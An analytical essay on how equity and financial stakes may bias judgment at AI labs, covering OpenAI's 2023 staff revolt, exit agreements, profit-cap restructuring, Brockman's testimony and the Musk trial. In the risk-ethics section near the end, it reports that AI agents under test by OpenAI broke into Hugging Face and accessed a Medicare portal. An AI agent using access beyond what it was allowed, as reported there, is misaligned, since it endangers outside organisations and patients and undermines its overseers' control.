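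"Wall Street and the Housing Bubble" used public records to trace every home bought or sold by 400 mid-level managers in the mortgage securities business, mostly drawn from the attendance list of an industry conference in January 2006. It compared them with 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who didn't practise property law. In 2005, near the top of the market, the mortgage managers who already owned a home made about 12 purchases of a second or more expensive home per 100 people. The analysts made about 7 and the lawyers about 8, though the difference from the lawyers could be due to chance.

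The managers lost money buying and selling homes. Compared with keeping the homes they owned in 2000, their trades over the next decade did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts'. Managers who issued mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those who invested in them, though they should have done better if they had known what they were selling. Cheng suggests in Tuck School of Business' *What the Bankers Knew* that bankers may have been caught up in the hype and missed warnings they could otherwise have seen.

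The study can't establish that the mortgage managers' pay kept them from seeing the housing crash coming. The managers had also received larger pay rises than the analysts, which gave them more to spend on houses. Cheng and colleagues found little sign that this explained the purchases, but they say their tests cannot identify why the managers were unaware of the coming crash. The managers may have absorbed their colleagues' optimism, or a careful observer with the same information might not have foreseen the crash either.

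For AI companies, the study mainly weakens the common argument that insiders must know best because their own money is at risk. An employee who keeps shares they could sell probably expects the company to do well, but the mortgage managers expected house prices to do well and were wrong. Holding company shares is also weaker evidence of belief than buying a house, since people hold them partly out of loyalty. A share price reflects only the harm that investors expect to pay for, so an employee could correctly predict that it would rise while a model seriously harmed people who were never compensated.

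The comparison with mortgage bankers is imperfect, because few of them publicly warned that their industry might ruin the economy, whereas senior people at AI companies often warn about their products. If a financial stake has biased them, it is more likely to have affected their judgement of whether their own company's next model is dangerous than of whether advanced AI is dangerous in general.

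### Stock options, whistleblowing and product recalls

Someone can see a problem and still have a financial reason to keep quiet about it. Overstating profits raises a company's share price, so employees with stock options gain as long as nobody reports it. *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary staff more options while misreporting than in other years, and more than comparable companies did. Among the misreporting companies, those that granted more options were more likely to avoid whistleblower allegations.

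The sample covered 784 shareholder lawsuits and other actions against 663 companies, according to the business publication CFO. Between the start of the misreporting and its discovery, the companies granted ordinary employees options averaging 2.49% of all their shares, compared with 1.62% at the control companies. Fortune (2017) reports a much smaller difference of 14% more options during the periods of alleged misreporting, so the two figures must come from different comparisons.

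Sloan, an accounting scholar, replied in *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* that the evidence was intriguing but "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". Nobody observed an employee discovering fraud and then staying silent because of options. A company with overpriced shares has other reasons to pay people in options, since they look generous and cost no cash. A lack of allegations could mean either that staff kept quiet or that fewer of them knew.

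In *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019) found that when ordinary employees received more of their pay in options, companies did more to manage their reported earnings. They did so by changing business decisions (postponing research spending is a typical example) rather than by adjusting the accounts. The link was weaker where monitoring was more intense, and neither a shortage of cash nor overpriced shares explained it. So options seem to affect the everyday decisions of employees well below the top, at least when they can influence the numbers that investors watch.

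OpenAI and Anthropic offer equity widely as ordinary pay, whether or not the company is doing well, and there is no need to assume that they do it to buy silence. But the shares give employees a reason to stay quiet, whatever the company's motive for granting them. An employee who publishes a damaging test result stands to lose money on their own shares, while the benefit goes to strangers who may never learn the employee's name. Colleagues stand to lose money too, and can blame the employee who published the result.

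Adam Wowak and two colleagues at the University of Notre Dame studied whether pay affects product safety, which is closer to the problem at AI companies than false accounts are. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) reports that they followed 386 chief executives of public companies regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration from 2004 to 2011. Companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in stock options over two years tended to have more product recalls the year after. A press article quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016) says that moving from 25% options to 75% raised the probability of a later recall by 35%. This is presumably a relative increase, so a 10% chance would become 13.5%.

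The researchers think this happens because options reward chief executives for a rising share price but cost them nothing if it falls, which encourages them to be aggressive when they should be thorough. This explanation fits new options, whose exercise price is close to the current share price, but it fits most of Anthropic's options badly, because someone with the right to buy an $83 share for $1.30 loses nearly as much as a shareholder when the price drops. Wowak's team did not study restricted stock, though he thinks it gives a more balanced incentive because its owners lose money when a risk goes wrong. Boards that want a bold strategy may also choose bold executives and pay them in options, in which case the options would not cause the recalls.

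According to Gilroy, founders who were still chief executives seemed more or less immune to the effect. NC State, summarising the same research, makes the weaker claim that options influence these founders less than they influence other chief executives. This might count in favour of Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who is a founder. But Wowak suggests the reason is that founders want to protect their companies, and that helps outsiders only when protecting the company also protects outsiders.

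### Who joins and who stays

Applicants who expect a company to grow will value a share grant more than those who think it should slow down or that governments will force it to. A lab that pays heavily in equity may therefore attract optimists even if it never asks applicants about risk. Vesting then makes it expensive to leave. At Anthropic, unvested options were worth about $46 billion on paper shortly before the listing.

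Resignations can change the balance of opinion in a company even if nobody changes their mind. If 30 people on a team of 100 think the company is taking unacceptable risks, and half of them resign, only 15 of the remaining 85 are worried, and the proportion has fallen from 30% to about 18%. Managers who then asked the team whether a model was safe would hear a more reassuring answer than they would have heard before the resignations.

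By April 2025 OpenAI had lost several leading safety staff, including Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and Miles Brundage, and had disbanded two teams that worked on long-term risks, according to Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", CNBC reported. These departures show that a financial stake does not keep everyone at a company, but they may also have left OpenAI with fewer people inclined to object.

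People also join AI labs for reasons other than money. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, said in a court declaration that the company had used its charter to "attract and retain idealistic talent". Anthropic recruited most of its early employees from the AI safety community. It has since grown to more than 5,000 people. Three former employees and two others familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture. The rising value of its shares may have contributed, but almost any company that grew so quickly would have trouble keeping its early culture.

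### The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's employees then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and within days Altman was chief executive again. The employees had overturned the decision of a board whose legal duty was to OpenAI's mission and not to its investors.

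The employees were also about to sell shares, and Obsolete reports that the sale, worth billions of dollars, was in doubt. An internal OpenAI document obtained by CNBC dates the company's third tender offer to between November 2023 and March 2024. In at least two of OpenAI's first three tenders, current employees could sell up to $10 million each. If Altman had stayed away and investors had lost confidence, many people would have lost the chance to sell their shares, perhaps for years.

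OpenAI staff had a financial reason to want Altman back, but they also had others. The board had given them almost no explanation for firing him. The Wall Street Journal reported only later that OpenAI executives had collected dozens of examples of what it called Altman's "alleged lies and other toxic behavior". Employees who didn't know about these examples could reasonably think that the board had acted recklessly. Many employees liked Altman or felt loyal to him. Some may have believed that the mission would suffer if the company collapsed and its researchers scattered.

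As more employees signed, signing became safer and the pressure to sign grew. Once most of them had said they would leave, staying meant working for a nearly empty company, so each signature made the next one easier to give. Anyone who refused would have stood out in an office where nearly everybody had signed.

If money had been the main reason, employees with more to sell should have been more likely to sign. Nobody appears to have published figures that would test this. But nearly everybody signed, so the signatories must include many recent recruits with few or no vested units, to whom the coming sale can't have mattered much. Most likely, employees' financial stakes reinforced a reaction that would have been strong anyway. These stakes may have mattered most to senior employees, who had the largest holdings and the most influence over everyone else.

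The episode also showed that a board with no financial stake can still be unable to act against people who have one. A legal scholar told Obsolete that when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it judged whether directors were independent by whether they held equity in the company. But the company's value depended on researchers who held equity and could leave.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

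An employee who holds ordinary shares loses money by criticising the company only if the criticism lowers the share price. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements put much more money at risk. According to internal memos reported by CNBC, the company told departing employees that they could keep equity they had already earned only if they signed a general release, which included a promise never to disparage OpenAI.

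If a critical article reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, a former employee with $10 million in vested units who was free to speak would lose $100,000. Under the exit terms, the same person could lose the full $10 million for refusing to promise silence, even though the units had already vested and even if the article had no effect on the company's value.

Even people who kept their units could find them hard to sell. OpenAI warned departing employees in their exit paperwork that they would be unable to take part in future tender offers if they did not sign. Participants also had to comply with all applicable company policies "as determined by OpenAI". In at least two tenders, former employees could sell up to $2 million each, a fifth of the limit for current employees, and OpenAI dealt separately with people who had gone to work for competitors.

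Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, left in 2024 and by his own account refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, expecting that this would cost him his vested equity. He did so to stay free to criticise the company, and he had no reason then to think that it would back down. His refusal is therefore unusually strong evidence that a large stake doesn't silence everyone.

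OpenAI dropped the requirement after the terms became public in May 2024, and wrote to former employees about the change. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now". Kokotajlo therefore probably kept his units. Some former staff were still uneasy. One asked OpenAI whether it would ever exclude people from tenders or force them to sell their units at a price described as fair market value, and had received no answer when CNBC published its report in June. OpenAI said that it had offered all eligible current and former employees the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked or what they had signed, and that it did not expect this to change.

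In the same month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked in an open letter for the right to warn the public. They wanted companies to give up non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns, tolerate open criticism, and not retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. According to Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, seven of the signatories had left OpenAI, four still worked there, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, argued that without government oversight the public had to rely on AI companies to govern themselves while profit pushed those companies to move fast.

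Thirteen people are too few to measure anything. Nobody can count the people who signed OpenAI's release and then kept a serious concern to themselves, either, because they left no record. The agreements do show that a financial stake can restrict what people say without distorting their judgement, since everyone who signed might have seen the risks clearly.

OpenAI's control over who could sell its units gave it strong leverage over holders because the units had no public market. A former employee of a listed company can sell vested shares through a broker once any lock-up ends, whatever they have said about the company. In this respect, Anthropic's listing probably made its former staff freer to criticise it, even though it also made many of them much richer.

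### Employees who spoke out in 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in early September 2026 that he was quitting. He feared that his employer and its competitors were building self-improving tools that could destroy humanity, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. Anthropic had already filed for its listing. When the shares began trading about ten weeks later, Coxon was outside the company's San Francisco headquarters with more than 100 protesters, who demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human involvement.

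NDTV reported in September 2026 that he left before his equity vested, but no public account seems to give the number of shares or their value. If NDTV is right, he gave up at least part of a grant shortly before it would have had a public market price, which few people would do for show. His case shows that the incentive to stay can fail, but not how often it succeeds, because an employee who had the same fears and waited for the next vesting date would not have made the news.

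In the same week, according to Hindustan Times, Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" if it raised the odds of surviving AI by 1%. If we take this literally, a person with $10 million in shares who gave up all of it for one percentage point would be valuing survival at $1 billion. That is far more than most people will pay to reduce a risk to themselves alone, so he is presumably thinking of everyone else too.

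But nobody can offer Thomas that trade. An employee in his position decides whether to approve a doubtful test, delay a project for two weeks or write a stronger warning, without knowing how any of these decisions will affect humanity's chances. The experiments with agents and auditors suggest that bias enters through small, ambiguous judgments like these. Someone could sincerely prefer survival to any amount of money and still decide too quickly that a model is safe. Thomas's statement is better evidence of his values and his willingness to speak publicly while employed than of the accuracy of his judgment.

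The largest show of concern is the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which more than 1,100 employees signed. That many signatures make it hard to argue that equity has silenced the workforce or that only a few eccentrics are worried. But the signatories are a minority of the people at the leading labs, since Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees. Those who did not sign may have disagreed with the letter, been afraid to sign, or disliked open letters.

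Employees give up much less by signing than by resigning. Signatories keep their jobs, their vested shares and their unvested grants unless the company punishes them, and it can hardly punish hundreds of people at once. The risk also depends on timing. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk each agreed that AI development needed to slow down, as Hindustan Times reported. After that, employees of their companies who called for a slower pace were agreeing with their own leaders.

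A general slowdown might not reduce the value of a signatory's shares much. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, but if all of them slow down together, the leaders keep their lead and may spend less on computing power. Some sceptics made a similar point about the executives, suggesting that OpenAI and Anthropic had financial reasons to delay their listings while they struggled with rising costs. The signatories may be sincere, but signing the letter is weak evidence of what they would do if safety required their own company to fall behind its rivals.

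Resigning and signing a letter also affect the company differently. Coxon's departure was more convincing than any letter because he made a sacrifice to leave, but it removed a worried researcher from the place where people decide whether models are safe. The 1,100 signatories can still refuse to approve a test or argue against a release, but they also still own shares that give them a financial reason not to.

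## Gaining from the restructuring itself: OpenAI from 2019 to 2026

Insiders who help remove a limit on their own profits gain from the decision itself, whereas an evaluator who passes a doubtful model gains only if the decision raises the company's share price. OpenAI changed its structure in 2019, when it set up a company that could give staff a share of future profits, and again in 2025, when it removed the cap on those profits. Both times, some of the people who shaped or defended the change stood to make money from it.

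OpenAI had expected this kind of conflict. In its charter, it promised to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders". Under the structure it announced in 2019, only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the new company, and only those without stakes could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Employees signed agreements that the charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) collected these promises in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's plan to restructure again.

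### The critics' argument

The letter went to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee OpenAI's nonprofit and could have challenged the plan in court. The full argument against OpenAI's insiders has four steps:

1. OpenAI held its assets for a public purpose.
2. The profit cap and the nonprofit's control protected the public's share of the profits and its safety.
3. Insiders with influence gained when the restructuring weakened these protections.
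4. Their judgment that the restructuring served the mission therefore deserves little weight.

The letter argues at length for the first two and mostly asks questions about the third, such as which directors had conflicts of interest and whether any would receive equity. More than 30 people signed it, including the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Oliver Hart and ten former OpenAI employees. Less than two weeks earlier, twelve former employees had asked a federal judge to consider a brief in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025) reports that they accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to the company. Five of the twelve also signed the letter.

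The critics may have had interests of their own. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that some of the former employees now worked at Anthropic, and the letter's organisers answered that none of the signatories from OpenAI worked there. Any signatory who still held OpenAI units was arguing against their own financial interest, since removing the cap would raise the maximum payout on those units.

The letter opposed an earlier plan than the one OpenAI carried out. Under the earlier plan, the nonprofit would have given up control of the company and turned to charitable work in health, education and science. By October 2025 OpenAI had agreed to leave the nonprofit formally in control, but it still removed the caps.

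### Who created the value

OpenAI's articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and rule out "the private gain of any person". AGI here means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors gave OpenAI $130.5 million while it was purely a nonprofit. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came with no conditions (The Decoder, 2026). But a charity must use donations for its stated purpose even if the donor sets no conditions.

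One objection is that donors did not create most of OpenAI's value. They gave $130.5 million, about 0.015% of the $852 billion at which investors valued the company in 2026. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that staff had built it "through blood, sweat and tears" in the years after Musk left, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The founders also did not expect people to work for charity wages. In a May 2015 email, Sam Altman suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology for the world while the people working on it received "startup-like compensation if it works".

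This is a good argument for paying staff well, but a weaker one for letting them own whatever is left over. A surgeon may spend 20 years building up a charitable hospital's reputation, but the hospital still belongs to the charity. OpenAI's charitable purpose also helped create the company's value by attracting researchers. Brockman testified that the mission had given OpenAI the "moral high ground" over competitors such as Google DeepMind, according to Askhoma's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*. The early employees could already become very rich under the cap, so it is harder to justify also giving them a share of the profits above it, which OpenAI had promised to the nonprofit.

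### Whether OpenAI needed to remove the cap

OpenAI's main defence was that it needed the money. In a court filing quoted in the letter, it said its structure made it hard to attract investors and skilled staff, because every significant competitor could offer them ordinary equity. So part of the official case for the restructuring was that it would appeal to employees. This is a legitimate reason if a lab can't otherwise recruit, but the researchers who would receive the equity are also the people best placed to say how much they need.

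Investors had also attached conditions to their money. According to Obsolete, OpenAI might have had to pay back $26.6 billion if it had not restructured. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its nonprofit governance. These pressures were real, but OpenAI's leaders had helped create the deadline by accepting the investors' conditions. The letter asked whether the board had formally approved a funding round on these terms, and what information it had seen.

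Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago who signed the letter, denied that a cap of 100 times the money invested would limit OpenAI's fundraising. The arithmetic supports him, because if the same multiple applied to people who invested at a valuation of $300 billion, the company would have to be worth about $30 trillion before the cap reduced their returns. Yet investors did insist on a change, perhaps because the later ones had much lower caps, found the structure too unfamiliar, or mainly objected to the nonprofit's control. If control was the problem, it is odd that they went ahead when the nonprofit formally kept control, unless they expected this to make little difference.

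More investment followed the restructuring. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, and OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026. Nobody can know how much it would have raised with the cap in place.

The more basic objection from Hedley and the other signatories was that raising money was never OpenAI's purpose. More money helps the mission only if humanity is better off when OpenAI builds AGI before its competitors. The signatories questioned this, citing reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests and broken a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a safety team. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first.

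### What the nonprofit gave up

The nonprofit exchanged its claim on profits above the cap for a 26% stake. Whether it lost money depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps limited investors and employees to a total of *C*, with everything above that going to the nonprofit, and OpenAI ends up worth *V*. The nonprofit would have received *V* − *C* under the old terms, or nothing if *V* is below *C*, and it gets 0.26*V* under the new ones. It therefore lost money only if *V* is more than *C*/0.74, or about 1.35 times *C*. The table uses an invented *C* of $1 trillion and ignores taxes, the issue of new shares and the nonprofit's warrant.

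| OpenAI's final value | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30 trillion | $29 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

So the nonprofit does better under the new terms if OpenAI is a moderate success and much worse if it is an enormous one. The warrant makes up part of the difference if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years. Obsolete cites a report that the nonprofit could receive shares worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI reached a value of $5 trillion. In the table's $5 trillion example, that would still leave the nonprofit far short of $4 trillion.

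OpenAI's defenders can reply that the two columns should not be compared at the same valuation, because removing the cap could make the company more valuable. A smaller share of a larger company can be worth more. If OpenAI would have reached only $1 trillion with the cap but reaches $5 trillion without it, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of nothing. But this argument assumes that the cap was limiting OpenAI's growth, and the public has mostly had to rely on OpenAI and its investors for that claim.

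Altman gave a different reason when he announced in May 2025 that OpenAI would remove the caps. He wrote that a cap made sense when it looked as though there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AI companies. The argument is coherent, because competition makes huge profits less likely. But competition also makes the cap less likely to matter, as Obsolete pointed out, so it is strange that investors cared so much about removing it. They may have wanted shares that were easier to value and sell. Or they may have seen a real chance that OpenAI would reach the cap, in which case the nonprofit gave up something valuable.

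The nonprofit's control is harder to value than its share of the profits. The letter argued that no price could compensate for losing that control, and compared the earlier plan to a nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good causes. Under the final terms, the nonprofit alone appoints and removes the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt the release of a model. The attorneys general also obtained a rule that keeps shareholders' interests out of safety decisions. Page Hedley, a former employee who had opposed OpenAI's plans, called parts of the deal "silver linings". Todor Markov, another former employee who had opposed them, thought the outcome was better than he had expected.

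But the nonprofit and the company then had the same directors, except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sat only on the nonprofit's board, and directors are unlikely to remove themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the restructuring the greatest theft in human history, partly because he thought control alone was worth 20% to 40% of the company. If so, the nonprofit's 26% stake might pay for the control and leave nothing for the lost profits. But his calculation assumes the nonprofit sold its control, so it works only if the control it kept is mostly a formality.

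### The directors and Sam Altman

Few of the people who formally decided on the restructuring seem to have held equity in OpenAI. Brockman was not on the board when the deal closed in October 2025, and Altman had told Congress in 2023 that independent directors held no equity. The 2019 voting rule probably would not have barred any of them from voting, because it covered only financial stakes in OpenAI itself.

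Directors can have other interests in a company. The OpenAI Files, a project by two watchdog groups, alleged that Bret Taylor (the chair), Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo each ran businesses that bought from OpenAI or could benefit from its commercial activity. California required a majority of the new company's directors to be independent but let the board decide who qualified. Altman can't qualify because he is an employee. If Taylor, Ogunlesi and D'Angelo don't qualify either, only four of the eight directors are independent, one short of a majority.

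There are two reasons to discount the allegation somewhat. One of the two watchdog groups also signed the letter against the restructuring, and a customer of OpenAI has no obvious reason to care who receives profits above a cap. But a customer does benefit if OpenAI is well funded and releases new models quickly, so the directors' business ties may matter more for later safety decisions than for the removal of the cap. Obsolete also notes that Fidji Simo sat on the nonprofit's board while it pursued the restructuring and then became OpenAI's chief executive of applications. That would have been a conflict of interest if she was considering the job while still a director, but Obsolete does not claim that she was.

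Unusually for a chief executive, Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI, though he confirmed in court that he has an indirect interest through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. He also testified that he gave the nonprofit $3.75 million when it started and later gave employees equity interests of his own worth "a multiple of that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The size of the Y Combinator interest is not public, but Altman probably gained far less from the cap's removal than OpenAI's large shareholders did. The argument that insiders wanted the restructuring for the money is therefore weakest for Altman, who led it.

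His outside investments create other conflicts. He has put hundreds of millions of dollars into Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company, and left its board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together. Leaving the board removed him from Helion's side of the negotiations, but a contract with OpenAI could still make his Helion shares more valuable. More capital for OpenAI would also give him more power as its chief executive, regardless of what he owned.

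### Greg Brockman's testimony

Brockman had much more to gain from equity. On 4 May 2026 he agreed in court that his stake was worth nearly $30 billion, or about 3.5% of OpenAI at its latest valuation. He had invested none of his own money, according to AP's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked about a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The founders discussed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company that year.

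Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Molo then asked Brockman why he had not donated the bulk of his earnings to the nonprofit. The Slop, a small news site, quotes Brockman as answering "That's not how I think about it" and reports that he objected to the assumptions in the question. No larger outlet seems to have printed that reply, so the wording is uncertain. In another answer, he told the court that "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission", according to Analytics Insight's *Elon Musk’s Lawyer Questions Brockman Over Nearly $30B OpenAI Stake*. He also denied that his stake breached a duty to humanity, arguing that OpenAI had built "the most well-capitalized nonprofit in human history".

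The journal entry is good evidence that Brockman was thinking about money while he helped plan OpenAI's structure. It doesn't establish that money was his main reason for wanting a for-profit arm, since people can write down one motive among several. He also testified that when he received his stake in 2018, nothing suggested that OpenAI would ever succeed financially. If so, he was hoping for a fortune but had little reason to expect one. By 2025, when OpenAI removed the cap, he no longer had to guess, because his stake was already worth billions.

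Most of the $30 billion may have nothing to do with the 2025 restructuring. Brockman already had his stake, and its value rose mainly because OpenAI grew. His gain from the removal of the cap depends on how his own cap worked, which he does not appear to have disclosed. Suppose he could keep at most 100 times what his units were worth when he received them. If they were worth $100 million, the cap would have limited him to $10 billion, and its removal has given him another $20 billion. If they were worth $300 million or more, the cap would not have cost him anything yet. Reports of the trial give the size of his fortune, but his conflict of interest over the restructuring depends mostly on the difference between his payout with the cap and without it.

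Brockman also had financial ties to Altman. In 2017 Altman gave him a share of his family office, the firm that manages Altman's personal wealth, which was then worth $10 million. Brockman confirmed this in court, and Askhoma describes the share as his initial pay at OpenAI. When Musk later learned of it, Jared Birchall, the head of Musk's family office, warned him by email that Brockman would have "a greater allegiance to Sam as a result", according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI co-founder discloses nearly $30 billion stake, financial ties to Altman* (2026). Asked in court whether he was loyal to Altman, Brockman replied, "I don't know I would say it quite like that."

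A nonprofit's leaders are supposed to check one another, which is hard if one has privately paid the other. The stake that Altman gave Brockman in Altman's family office matters more as a reason to side with Altman than as a bet on OpenAI, because the office invests widely and might not gain much when OpenAI does well. Brockman also owned shares in Helion and in Cerebras, a chipmaker that OpenAI had at times discussed buying and has since agreed to buy chips from. An ordinary corporate conflict policy would cover such holdings, but the trial reports do not make clear whether he stepped out of OpenAI's decisions about those companies.

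### Musk's own interests and the verdict

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. In 2023 he founded a competing AI company, xAI. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June, a month after the trial. Musk wanted the court to award more than $100 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit and to remove Altman and Brockman. None of the money would have gone to him, but xAI would have gained if OpenAI had lost its leaders and had to undo its restructuring.

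Musk had not always objected to a for-profit OpenAI either. In early 2018 he proposed taking a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*. The other founders refused. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the lawsuit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk's motives are a good reason to distrust his account of what the founders promised one another, but they don't affect whether Brockman's journal or Birchall's email is genuine.

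Musk had dropped his fraud claims by the time the trial opened on 27 April 2026. Only two of the 26 claims in his 2024 complaint went to trial, according to Fortune (2026): breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had left his antitrust claims for a later phase. She used an advisory jury, whose verdict she was free to reject. On 18 May its nine members found unanimously, after deliberating for less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits* explains. Musk said he had understood the extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. OpenAI argued that someone so close to it should have known far earlier.

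The jurors found that the claims were filed too late, and the verdict form required them to stop there, so they never considered whether OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust or enriched themselves unjustly. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict and dismissed the claims. Brockman and Altman won this phase of the case, but the court did not decide whether either had done anything wrong.

Musk promised to appeal, and some headlines reported that he already had. He had not yet formally done so according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language article that cites court records up to August 2026. A losing party normally has to wait until a court has dealt with the whole case, and Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft were still open. On 19 May he had asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal at once, but she had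 not done this. She had also appointed a mediator, so a settlement could end the dispute before any appeal. (xAI has gone to the appeals court in a different case, about trade secrets.)

### Lawful, good for the public, or fairly decided

It is easy to confuse whether the restructuring was lawful, whether it was good for the public, and whether the people who decided on it were fit to judge. When critics raise the last question, OpenAI's defenders often respond by addressing whether it was lawful.

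OpenAI's best evidence that the restructuring was lawful is that the attorneys general of both states agreed not to object as long as OpenAI met their conditions. They had the power to sue and had seen far more than the public. But a decision not to sue is not a ruling that the restructuring was legal, and both attorneys general are elected officials dealing with a very powerful company. OpenAI executives had privately discussed leaving California, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Obsolete, while Altman says he assured the state's attorney general that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued. Gonzalez Rogers had thought the charitable trust claim strong enough for a trial. The restructuring will probably stand without a court ever testing whether it served the charity's purpose.

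Whether the restructuring was good for the public depends largely on whether OpenAI could have kept growing with the profit cap in place. If it could have, the public gave up most of its share of the profits in the outcomes where AI makes a few companies extraordinarily rich. If it couldn't have, 26% of a thriving company is a good result for a charity that began with $130.5 million. The effect on safety depends on whether directors who sit on both boards ever use the nonprofit's powers against the company. Knowing whether the restructuring was lawful, or whether the people who decided it had conflicts of interest, isn't enough to tell whether it turns out well for the public.

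OpenAI's case for the restructuring is weakest on whether the right people made the decision. Investors had set a deadline, senior staff had large sums at stake, and the directors had little practical independence from either group, as the staff revolt of 2023 had shown. The attorneys general, who came closest to being disinterested, bargained hard over safety but let OpenAI remove its profit cap.

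The insiders may be right about the restructuring, but because they gained from it, their assurances should count for little without evidence that other people can check. The letter had asked the attorneys general to obtain OpenAI's internal estimates of how much the profits above the cap were worth. If OpenAI published those estimates, along with the terms on which investors had offered money under the old structure, outsiders could judge the exchange for themselves.

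## Whether it is wrong to profit from a risk to others

An employee whose judgment is sound may still do wrong by making money from a product that endangers other people. An evaluator at Anthropic might own $10 million in shares and still test every model fairly and never soften a report. But her shares become more valuable when the company sells more powerful models, and the people those models might harm get none of that money.

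The argument against an AI lab employee who gains if her company's work continues is that the work exposes people to a serious risk without their consent, and that it is wrong for her to contribute to it for private gain. She could reply that outsiders benefit too, that the law permits the work, that someone else would do her job if she left, or that a careful person inside the company makes its products safer.

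### Who bears the risk, who benefits and who decides

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, gives each person affected by a risky decision one or more of three roles: being exposed to the risk, benefiting from it, or deciding on it. He then looks for ethically problematic combinations of these roles. His method builds on the three-party model, which he and Hélène Hermansson developed earlier using examples from the railways.

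An AI company's leaders make the decisions and benefit from them. Most employees also benefit, often enormously, but have little say. Outsiders bear risk with no say at all, and they may have little connection to the company. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). This affected Hugging Face's staff and, potentially, the developers who relied on the site. OpenAI agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance scheme for older people and some people with disabilities. The people at risk were the officials who run the system and the patients who depend on it, many of whom have presumably never used an OpenAI product.

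The three-party model includes seven questions about how the roles relate. The table gives a paraphrase of each question and its answer as applied to people outside an AI company.

| Question | Answer for outsiders |
|---|---|
| Do the exposed people benefit? | Many do, but not in proportion to their risk |
| Do they get a fair share of the benefits for the risk they bear? | Probably not, since shareholders get most of the profit |
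| Could compensation make the division fairer? | For some harms, if someone actually pays it |
| Do the exposed people decide? | Only indirectly, through their governments |
| Do they have the relevant information? | Mostly what the companies choose to publish |
| Are there people whom nobody can inform or include? | Yes, such as small children and people not yet born |
| Does the decision-maker gain from other people's exposure? | Usually |

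Employees share the risk of at least the largest disasters, since advanced AI that killed everybody would kill the people who built it. This makes their confidence in their work more credible, but it doesn't give them permission to put others at risk, any more than risking his own life gives a drunk driver that permission.

### Risk without consent

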